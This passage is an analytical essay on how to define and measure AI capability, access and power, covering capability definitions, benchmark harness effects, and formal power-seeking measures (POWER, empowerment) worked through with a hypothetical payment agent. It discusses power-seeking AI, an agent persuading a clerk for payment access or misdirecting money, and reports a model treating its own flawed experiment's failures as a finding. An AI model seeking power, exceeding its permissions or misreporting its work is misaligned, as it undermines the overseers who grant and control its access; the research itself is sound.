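Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can gain or lose advanced capabilities without changing. Suppose its one exceptional skill is breaking a cipher that most banks use. If the banks switch to a different cipher, the system can still break the old one, but it no longer has advanced capabilities. Carlsmith accepts this, writing that the power a skill brings "can shift dramatically as the social and technological landscape changes". He tolerates the imprecision because his argument doesn't depend heavily on the details.

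The definition isn't circular, though, because a system can be excellent at tasks that bring power and have no power itself if nobody lets it do them. Similarly, a marketable skill is one that employers will pay for, but an unemployed welder can have one and still have no income. If the factories all buy robots, her skill stops being marketable even though she hasn't forgotten how to weld. Carlsmith also avoids a definition based on "transformative AI", which some writers use to mean AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He points out that a change on that scale is the result he is trying to forecast, not its cause.

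A less obvious problem is that the definition may count an AI system as capable because of power that goes to somebody else. If an AI system wins a price war, its owner gets the profits, whereas a human strategist who wins one may get a bonus and a promotion. Carlsmith says he would rather include some systems that turn out not to be threatening, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

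He also gives a stricter threshold that he prefers, at which machines can, without help, do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This threshold doesn't mention power, but whether a system meets it still depends on society, because wages vary. If a system uses $30 of computing on a job that a person does for $25, it fails the test for that job, but it passes if the wage rises to $35.

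Carlsmith wanted to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously. A definition that changes with society suits that purpose but is less useful for explaining how a system became powerful. If the number of systems with advanced capabilities doubled in a year, the figure alone wouldn't show whether the systems had improved or society had come to rely more on what they could already do.

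### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability without reference to power. Roughly, they propose that a model can do something if its attempts to do it would reliably succeed. The task need not be useful to anyone, so the account covers trivial tasks, such as deleting an old calendar, as well as serious ones, such as breaking into a bank.

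A language model may not "try" in the way a person does. Harding and Sharadin say it tries to do a task when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by checking that the output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". A model that prints 57 because the user told it to answer 57 to everything would fail this test, even though 57 is correct.

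The test is meant to exclude luck and memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised the labels of these vases, he can get every one right without being able to detect forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on a standard test of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using crude rules such as looking for shared words. It did worse when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer.

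The account also helps separate capability from propensity. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, and a jailbreak gets it to try again. But suppose that after training, no prompt could ever get the model to try to write hate speech. Most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix from the philosophical literature, which requires that some suitable action be practically available to the model, and they would measure availability by how likely the model is to take that action. This fits the intuition that the model has lost the ability, but it brings propensity back into the definition of capability.

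Harding and Sharadin are mainly interested in general abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, rather than specific ones, such as being able to hit one on the next pitch. If a filter blocks every harmful text a model writes, the model keeps its general ability to write such texts but lacks the specific ability in that deployment. Similarly, the company's agent can write a $40,000 payment order, but the payment software blocks it.

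### The conditions that the account needs

A model's success also depends on the conditions under which it tries. Harding and Sharadin require only that there be some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. These include the prompt, the procedure for choosing each word from the model's scores, and any plug-ins. Their proposal then becomes:

A model can do X, relative to a range of conditions C, if under some conditions in C it reliably does X when it tries.

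Suppose a model cannot add six-digit numbers, but C includes a calculator that it knows how to use. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when the wording changes, so it passes the test for addition. The account gives something close to the absolute capability of Sharkey and colleagues if C includes every possible tool, and something close to practical power if C includes only what the current deployment allows. Harding and Sharadin restrict the conditions in this second way for a chatbot on a website. They would vary only the prompts, because users control nothing else.

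They could reply that a model with a calculator is a different model. On their view, it makes sense to treat surrounding software as part of the model if evaluators keep it the same in every test. But they also say that the choice of boundary is largely a matter of convention, and their own narrow convention excludes even the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes.

Capability can therefore be defined without mentioning power, but the definition must mention access. The definition used so far, what a system could do if well prompted and adequately equipped, leaves access unspecified because it doesn't say what counts as "adequately". It works only if it comes with a list of equipment, much as a car's fuel consumption figure means little without the speed at which it was measured.

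### Affordances as relations

If affordances also depend on what an agent can do, they are harder to separate from capability. For Gibson, an affordance was what an environment offers a particular animal. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. The philosopher Anthony Chemero later made this dependence more explicit by defining affordances as relations between features of an environment and the abilities of an animal.

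In a 1984 experiment, the psychologist William Warren asked short and tall people to judge whether they could climb stairs with steps of different heights. Both groups judged steps climbable up to about 0.88 times their leg length, or about 70 cm for someone with 80 cm legs. Chemero thought leg length was only a proxy for ability, since a stiff climber and a flexible one may have equally long legs.

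If the company gives its agent and a chess program the same email account, both have the affordance of email, as writing on AI usually uses the term. In Chemero's sense, only the agent has it, because the chess program cannot write a message. A more persuasive agent might also have the affordance of deceiving a supplier's clerk by email when a less persuasive one does not, so a list of affordances in this sense would depend on the agent's abilities.

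Access and ability are distinct, even though what an AI system can do depends on both. An administrator can list every account, password and network connection without knowing which model will use them, and these resources can stay the same when the model changes. She needs to know about the model only to work out what the resources would let it do. In AI, the word "affordances" covers both the resources and what they let a model do, so a list of affordances can look complete when it contains only the resources.

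Gibson treated affordances as independent of what the animal wants. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has no wish to write one. But it does so only where there is a postal service. As with Carlsmith's advanced capabilities, a change in society could remove the affordance without any change in the person or the box.

The staircase suggests two ways of measuring capability. Researchers could build a standard staircase and see who climbs it, which for AI means testing systems in a fixed environment. Or they could measure a property of the climber, such as leg length, that predicts which stairs the climber can manage. For AI, this would be a profile of the system's cognitive skills.

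### Fixing the test environment

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, build on Harding and Sharadin's background conditions. They want evaluators to describe how they accessed the model, its settings, its tools, any limits on words or queries and, where it matters, the hardware. A capability claim would then be about the model under those conditions, and another laboratory could check it.

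These details can greatly change a result. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a "Provider Adapter".

When a model scores higher in one setup than in another, the higher score is the better measure of capability if the setup only let the model show what it could already do. If the setup did part of the task, the score partly reflects the setup's contribution. Harding and Sharadin propose testing each model under the conditions where it does best, excluding any in which the model is doing some other task, such as repeating an answer from the prompt. They argue that giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that helps one model may hinder another.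 A reasonable compromise might be to give every model the same tools and put the same effort into finding good prompts for each.

When a model and its tools change together, the results are harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026 for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8% in the July results. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding than the earlier ones. This makes no difference to a client who only wants to know what an agent can deliver, but it makes the sixfold increase an unreliable guide to how much the models themselves improved.

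A fixed test also covers only what its designers thought of. Harding and Sharadin point out that many abilities have no benchmark, such as organising one particular person's calendar or writing beautiful poetry. For some abilities, like designing new pathogens, it would be dangerous to build a model that might have the ability just to run a test. They conclude that benchmarks can provide evidence of a capability but cannot be part of its definition.

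### Measuring cognitive skills

A profile of skills is meant to describe the system itself. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The definition refers to neither power nor access, but somebody still has to choose the tasks.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose them from the psychology of human intelligence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying the results of many kinds of mental test over more than a century. Each domain is worth 10 points. They scored two older OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025:

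| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and economically valuable know-how because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Their definition separates capability from power much more cleanly than Carlsmith's does.

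The memory score can still depend on what the model has access to. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information over the long term, but a company could give it a database for keeping notes. If evaluators count the database as part of the system they are testing, the total could rise to as much as 67 with no change to the model. If they don't, the profile may understate what the deployed agent can do. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as part of the system, just as they do for a fixed test.

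Measuring capability against a well-educated adult also makes it depend on society, because what such adults know keeps changing. One sample question is who the president of the United States is, so a model with fixed weights and no internet access can lose marks after an election. This effect is small and has nothing to do with how much power the answer brings.

Turning ten scores into one number requires another choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that in people a severe weakness in one domain usually impairs the whole, and extends the same idea to AI. It compares averages that penalise weaknesses to different degrees. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of full marks, averages of this kind have the form

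((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5's total is 57%. With p = 0.5 the total is about 49%, and as p approaches 0 it falls to 0, because one of the ten scores is 0. GPT-5's skills are the same in each case, but the total depends on how far one thinks strong reasoning makes up for having no long-term memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the psychological theory, which nobody designed to judge AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and set the pass mark. It recommends that researchers disclose those decisions. Even equal weighting reflects a judgment, because it counts hearing as much as reasoning. Someone worried about AI takeover would probably give more weight to planning and to understanding other people. Those weights would reflect which abilities bring power, much as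 Carlsmith's list of tasks does.

### Two models with similar index scores

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and also tests models on work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which graders applied Epoch's standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements, but their work on every task would still have needed revision. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set such a low word limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a finding about the models.

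The index had also put GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 close together, at 166 and 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164, while GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, ran six models on Epoch's work tests, and none met the employee standard. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tests, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

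This is good evidence that two models with the same total can differ a lot in what they can do for a particular employer, but not that capability depends on access, because the difference could come entirely from skills inside the models that the index measures poorly. In October, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. Benchmarks also tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade.

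Another test from the same month put the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They drew their 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and left out government and property. This is close to Carlsmith's method, with economic impact in place of power. If the economy changed enough, they would have to choose different fields, and the ranking could change even if both models stayed the same.

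The claim that a model can do a particular task with particular tools makes sense without any reference to power. But unless one model does better than another at everything, judging which is more capable overall requires deciding which tasks count and how much. People who care about power will weight tasks by how much they contribute to it.

### What would settle the question

None of these comparisons varies models and equipment separately. ARC-AGI-3 gives one model in two setups, the Remote Labor Index changed models and scaffolding together, and Epoch and GDPx used different tasks. A better experiment would give several models the same tasks with several sets of equipment, from a bare chat window to a full set of office accounts, and spend the same effort on prompting each combination. With two models, it might turn out in either of these ways:

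| | Chat window only | Tools and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1, model A | 40% | 60% |
| Outcome 1, model B | 30% | 50% |
| Outcome 2, model A | 40% | 50% |
| Outcome 2, model B | 30% | 70% |

In outcome 1, model A leads by 10 points with either set of equipment, so for these tasks people could call it more capable without mentioning equipment. In outcome 2, A leads by 10 points in the chat window but trails by 20 with tools, so nobody can say which model is more capable without specifying the equipment. The useful measure is the change in A's lead between the two sets of equipment, which is 0 points in outcome 1 and 30 in outcome 2. With 200 tasks, the standard error would be up to about 3.5 points for each score and about 7 for the change in the lead, if the errors were independent. A change of 30 points would therefore be clear, but a change of 10 might be chance. The tasks would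 also have to be hard, because if both models scored 99.9%, the test couldn't show a difference between them.

Chemero's theory suggests that something like outcome 2 will occur whenever models differ greatly in skill, because the same email account offers them different things. This is certain at the extremes, since a chess program gains nothing from an inbox. The changes may be small enough to ignore among the leading language models, which can all read, write and use software. If so, the company could compare two of them without first deciding exactly which accounts its agent will have.

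## Formal measures that treat power as a fact about the environment

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and quantifies it as POWER, the measure that most mathematical work on power-seeking AI builds on. Suppose the company tries two language models as its payment agent and gives each the same accounts. The two have exactly the same POWER, even if one is far better at the job. An older measure, empowerment, measures how much an agent can influence what it later observes. Both mostly describe the agent's position, though they partly reflect the agent itself because they depend on which actions it can take.

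### A decision process with four states

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These chances depend only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the state. A very small version of the company's agent might look like this:

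| State | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|
| Desk | Open the ledger or open the inbox |
| Ledger | Stay there |
| Inbox | Stay there |
| Off | Nothing |

A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. For example, a goal that is mainly about accurate accounts might give 1 for each step spent in the ledger state, 0.2 for each step in the inbox state and 0 for the other states. Later rewards count for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%.

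A policy says what the agent does in each state. For this goal, the best policy opens the ledger, and the total value of starting at the desk is

0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

Opening the inbox would be worth only 1.8.

### Calculating POWER

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total value of starting in s and following the best policy for goal R. In the example, it was 9. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step. For the goal about accounts, this gives (0.1/0.9) × (9 − 0) = 1, the reward for a step in the ledger. Finally, the formula averages over goals, which requires assumptions about how likely each goal is.

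The simplest choice is to draw every state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects the same reward for ever, and that reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. From the desk, the agent can settle in whichever of two places has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below x is x², so the average of the higher one is

∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3.

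If the company adds a payments page where the agent can also stay, the desk's POWER rises to 3/4. With n such places, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Each new place therefore adds less than the one before, and a second link to the same ledger adds nothing.

The ledger has a POWER of only 1/2, the same as Off, because an agent that has opened it has no choices left. POWER measures the options that remain, so an agent can lose POWER by achieving its goal.

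Neither of these values depends on γ, but others do. Suppose the agent has to return to the desk after every visit. It then gets the better of two rewards on every other step and the desk's reward in between, so the desk's POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

This is 0.61 when γ is 0.5, and it falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues obtain the same expression in one of their examples, for a state from which the agent can visit a better neighbour only every other step.

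### What the formula leaves out about the agent

V* assumes the best policy for every goal, so the formula doesn't depend on which policy a particular agent would find. The environment, the likely goals and the discount rate determine the POWER of every state. A highly capable model and an incapable one at the same desk therefore both get 2/3.

This has an odd consequence for security. Suppose the payments page asks for an eight-digit code that only the manager knows. Only one of the 100 million possible codes opens the page, but the set of all possible policies includes one that enters it on the first try. Requiring the code therefore barely changes the desk's POWER, at least if the agent is patient enough not to mind the extra step. A block that rejects every transfer lowers POWER, because no policy gets past it. A written rule that the agent could break has no effect on POWER unless the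 model includes consequences for breaking it. So POWER reflects the ways of enforcing a permission that would stop an agent that already knew everything.

Other people are part of the environment too. If the manager starts checking payments twice a day, the chances of moving between states change, and the agent's POWER may fall even though the agent itself hasn't changed. This fits the view that people and institutions grant AI systems most of their power.

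POWER also leaves out the agent's propensities. It averages over many goals, so it doesn't reflect which goal the agent has or what it would refuse to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even a perfect planner with a single goal may pass up POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with 2/3. For two thirds of goals, the best move is to the state with less POWER, because the other would be a detour.

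### How the agent gets back in

However, POWER depends on the agent as well as the outside world, because whoever builds the model has to list the actions the agent can take. A robot with an arm can do things that one without an arm can't, and an agent with a payment account can do things that a chatbot can't. The list therefore already reflects the agent's body, tools and enforced permissions before anyone calculates POWER.

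Skill can get in the same way, depending on how finely the modeller divides up the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent can open the ledger, or can first ask a clerk, once, for access to the payments page. If she agrees, it can settle in either place. If she refuses, it has only the ledger. Let p be the chance that she agrees. For a very patient agent, the POWER of this position is

p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 1/2.

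If "ask the clerk" is a single action, a clumsy language model that succeeds 30% of the time has a POWER of 0.55, and a persuasive one that succeeds 60% of the time has 0.60. If the modeller instead treats each typed character as an action, the probabilities describe how the clerk responds to any possible message, so they are the same for both language models. If some message would always persuade her, both have a POWER of 2/3.

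So the same difference in persuasiveness can count as part of the environment or disappear, depending on how the actions are described, and the mathematics doesn't determine which description is right. Anyone who uses POWER to compare two deployments should describe the actions at the same level of detail in both. With coarse actions like "ask the clerk", the result will partly measure capability.

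### Whose goals to average over

The result also depends on which goals are included in the average. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible goal is to be in the dead-end state, then that state has the most POWER.

They deal with this by comparing each set of goals with versions of it that move the same rewards to different states. For example, a goal might give 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. Moving the 1 around the four states gives four goals. Off has more POWER than the desk under one of them, the desk has more under two (when the 1 is on the ledger or the inbox), and they tie when the 1 is on the desk. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for any two states where the first offers a copy of every worthwhile option that the second offers. For any starting distribution of goals, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of the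 rearranged versions as it has less.

This shows that extra options usually help if every rearrangement counts equally, but real goals need not be spread evenly across the rearrangements. A company that trains an agent to stop when told is trying to produce one of the less common ones, and Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER needs a distribution over goals and that it counts luck as well as steering. Off's POWER of 1/2 is an example of luck, because an agent that is off can't steer anything but still gets the average reward of the state it is in. If the likely goals gave Off an average reward of 0.9, its POWER would be 0.9, well above the desk's 2/3, even though the agent still couldn't do anything.

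One way to avoid choosing goals is to compare the sets of futures that an agent could bring about. Oberman counts one state as at least as powerful as another if the agent could bring about every future from the first that it could from the second. But many pairs can't be ranked this way, and he gives the example of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. He regards POWER and empowerment as two ways of turning such a set into a single number, which agree when one set contains the other and may disagree when neither does. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power will rank an agent's options, so knowing that agents tend to seek power wouldn't help predict what they do in those situations.

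### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's power without reference to its goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *Empowerment*. They argued that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all have the same benefit, which is to give their owner more options. They compare this to the board game Othello, where players improved their strategy once they noticed the value of having many available moves.

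Counting moves isn't enough, because several moves may have the same result and one move may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as a message and its later observation as what arrives at the other end of a noisy line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line: the most information, in bits, that the observation could carry about the actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as

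E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

A is a sequence of n actions and S is the observation after them. H(S) is the uncertainty about that observation before the actions are known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once they are known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random.

In a deterministic world, the actions settle what the agent will observe, so H(S | A) is 0. H(S) is largest when every reachable observation is equally likely, which gives

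E = log₂(number of reachable observations).

From the desk, the agent can reach two places in one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Adding a payments page raises this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the agent is off, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, which fits the intuition about dead ends better than a POWER of 1/2 does. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If each of the two choices at the desk led to the wrong page 10% of the time, the agent would have only about 0.53 bits.

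Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure in a 10-by-10 maze, where an agent could move in four directions or stand still. The agent could take 5⁵ = 3,125 different sequences of five actions, but many end on the same square. Salge and colleagues report values between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which means the agent could reach about 11 squares from the worst position and 46 from the best.

Like POWER, empowerment concerns what an agent could do. The maximum assumes a controller that is free to choose any actions, whatever the agent's actual habits, so the measure gives a model no credit for planning well. (A variant in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) averages over the situations that a model reaches by its own behaviour, and so measures the model as well.)

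But empowerment, unlike POWER in its standard form, depends on what the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is higher near the box. If it can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same as if the box were absent. The company's agent would similarly gain no empowerment from a payment account if it never saw a balance, a receipt or a reply from a supplier. This makes sense for a measure meant to guide the agent's own choices, but not for a measure of danger, because the supplier loses the money whether or not the agent finds out. An auditor could avoid the problem by treating the whole state of the world as the agent's observation.

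Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its current situation. If the two links on the desk swap places at random each morning, an agent that can see which is which has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that can't has 0, because it is equally likely to reach the ledger or the inbox whichever link it picks.

### Horizons and whole histories

Turner and colleagues think POWER is the better measure for Markov decision processes. They object, among other things, that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n, the number of steps to look ahead, and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. The choice of n can greatly change the result, as it does for the agent that has to return to its desk after every visit. This agent has 1 bit of empowerment when n is odd, because it could be in either of two places, and 0 bits when n is even, because it is always back at the desk. Its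 empowerment keeps alternating between these values as n increases, whereas its POWER moves smoothly to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

Salge and colleagues discuss how the measure depends on the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the agent in the maze looks only one step ahead, a tiny locked room scores the same as an open field. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every position scores 6.6 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

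POWER has a version of this problem too. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably move between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So POWER also requires choosing how far ahead to look. Its advantage is that γ describes how much the agent cares about the future, while the analyst usually just chooses n.

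Turner and colleagues also object that the usual form of empowerment depends only on where the agent can end up. Suppose one agent's choice between the ledger and the inbox on Monday also fixes whether it works on invoices or contracts from Tuesday onwards. A second agent makes the two choices separately. Each agent has two possible places to be on each day, so both have 1 bit of empowerment on either day. But the second agent can combine the better Monday with the better Tuesday, while the first may have to give up one to get the other. The second agent therefore has more POWER, 0.67 compared with about 0.62 for the first, given uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5.

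They concede that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the capacity from actions to whole histories of states. The first agent has two possible histories and the second has four, so they would have 1 bit and 2 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues had already written in 2005 that the final observation could be replaced by the full sequence, and Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, have since developed a version in which the agent can react to what it observes along the way. The objection about histories therefore applies only to the common version of empowerment. The objection about horizons is harder to answer, because even a measure of whole histories has to stop after some number of steps.

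### Influence that nobody wants

A more basic difference is that empowerment counts influence whether or not it serves any goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a robot can help a person who has one of four goals. The robot can block all four goals and give the person control of seven switches unrelated to them. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and let the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. By this measure, the person has far more empowerment when they control the switches but can't reach any of the goals.

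POWER would avoid this mistake only if it averaged over a suitable set of goals. If the average covered just the person's four goals, the switches would add nothing. But if every state got its own random reward, as in the uniform case, each arrangement of the switches would be valuable under some goal, so the switches would add to POWER. Oberman objects to the distribution over goals, but without it POWER could not exclude pointless influence.

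In less contrived cases, measures that use goals partly agree with measures that don't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by how reliably a person could attain a goal from them. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two rankings put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order on average. These environments made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal for somebody and there were no useless switches.

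### Where each factor appears

Access, opportunity and capability end up in different parts of the mathematics:

| Factor | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | The available actions and where they lead | The same, plus what the agent can observe |
| Permissions | Only as far as enforcement changes where actions lead | The same |
| Opportunity | The present state | The present state, and whether the agent can recognise it |
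| Capability | Replaced by the best policy for each goal | Replaced by the most informative choice of actions |
| Propensity | Absent | Absent |

The manager's week away counts as an opportunity only if the state records that she is away. Even then, her absence may hardly change a patient agent's POWER. If the agent could easily bring about another such week, the 1 − γ bound suggests that being in one now makes little difference. The week matters much more if it won't come again, or if the agent could use it to get something it can keep.

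Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, even superhuman ones, and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but they say their theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also define a version of POWER for suboptimal agents. Standard POWER is best read as an upper limit. No model could exceed it on average across the chosen goals with the actions and accounts the company has given it, but a particular model may fall far below it.

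## Formal measures that include the agent's limits

Standard POWER assumes that an agent follows the best policy for every goal, whether or not it has any way of finding that policy. This implies something close to saying that you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy would lead you to buy the winning ticket. That conclusion seems wrong, and Turner and colleagues use the example to introduce a version of POWER for limited agents, which depends on the agent's skill as well as its position.

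### The policy an agent would find

This version starts from a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns a policy. Informally, it returns the best policy the agent knows of for that goal. The POWER of a state s is then

POWER_pol(s) = the average over goals R of (1 − γ) × V_pol(s′).

Here s′ is the state after the agent's first action, and V_pol(s′) is the value of following the agent's own policy from there. If pol always returns the best policy, the result is standard POWER. With no discounting, it is the agent's long-run average reward per step.

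Under this definition, a password can reduce an agent's power. Suppose the payments page again requires an eight-digit code, and the agent doesn't know it. The agent's POWER at the desk is about 2/3, as if the page weren't there, and it rises to 3/4 if the agent finds the code in an old email. This assumes that the agent can't keep guessing. An agent that tries random codes needs about 100 million attempts on average, which would take about three years at one per second, and without discounting, that delay doesn't affect the result. For the password to reduce POWER, the page has to lock after a few wrong codes, or the evaluator has to choose a γ that makes a reward three years away nearly worthless.

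Adding options can also reduce a limited agent's POWER, which never happens in the standard version. If an agent reliably picks the better of two pages but chooses at random among ten, adding eight pages reduces its POWER from 2/3 to 1/2.

Evaluators still have to decide what pol represents. If it is the best policy the agent knows, the agent's refusals don't affect the result, which fits the concept of practical power. If it is what the agent does when someone gives it the goal, an agent that refuses to misdirect money scores poorly on goals that require misdirecting it. The second interpretation is easier to observe, but it mixes propensity with capability.

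### Three agents and two branches

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that has five final outcomes. From the start, half of the agent's actions lead to a left branch and half to a right branch. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5. Because there are 10 to the power of 10 billion actions, an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find outcome 3 or outcome 4.

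If each outcome has an independent reward between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, an agent that can choose among n outcomes scores n/(n + 1), as before. In the table, the scores at the start follow directly from Turner and colleagues' worked example. The branch scores are a further calculation from their definition.

| Agent | Start | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
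| Can reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Can reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent that can reach three outcomes has more power on the left, where it has two choices, than on the right, where it has only one. The agent that can reach all five has more power on the right. So no ranking of the two branches holds for every agent.

This rules out some simple ways of combining capability and access. Moving from right to left adds 1/6 to one agent's power and subtracts 1/12 from the other's, so power can't be the sum of an agent score and a situation score, which would change by the same amount for both agents. The move also multiplies one agent's power by 4/3 and the other's by 8/9, so power can't be the product of the two scores, which would change by the same factor for both. The area of a rectangle is therefore too simple a comparison for practical power, because lengthening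 a rectangle always increases its area if its width stays the same.

An agent's limits can also reverse the direction in which it seeks power. With these rewards, the agent that knows three outcomes goes left for two thirds of goals, while the agent that knows all five goes right for three fifths of them. Someone who used standard POWER to predict the less capable agent's choice would usually be wrong. Limited agents can still tend to seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the power-seeking results from optimal agents to a wide range of other decision procedures.

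Agents can gain power by learning as well as by moving. If the company replaces the second agent with the third in the right branch, the agent's power rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although its access stays the same. The same replacement in the left branch doesn't change the agent's power. Before installing a better model, the company should therefore look for access that the old model had but couldn't use, such as a powerful script in a shared folder.

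### Averaging over environments

POWER for limited agents scores one agent in one situation. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) instead fixes the agent and averages its performance over every environment that a computer can describe. The measure formalises intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The universal intelligence of an agent π is

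Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every such environment μ. Each environment includes its own rewards, and so its own goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

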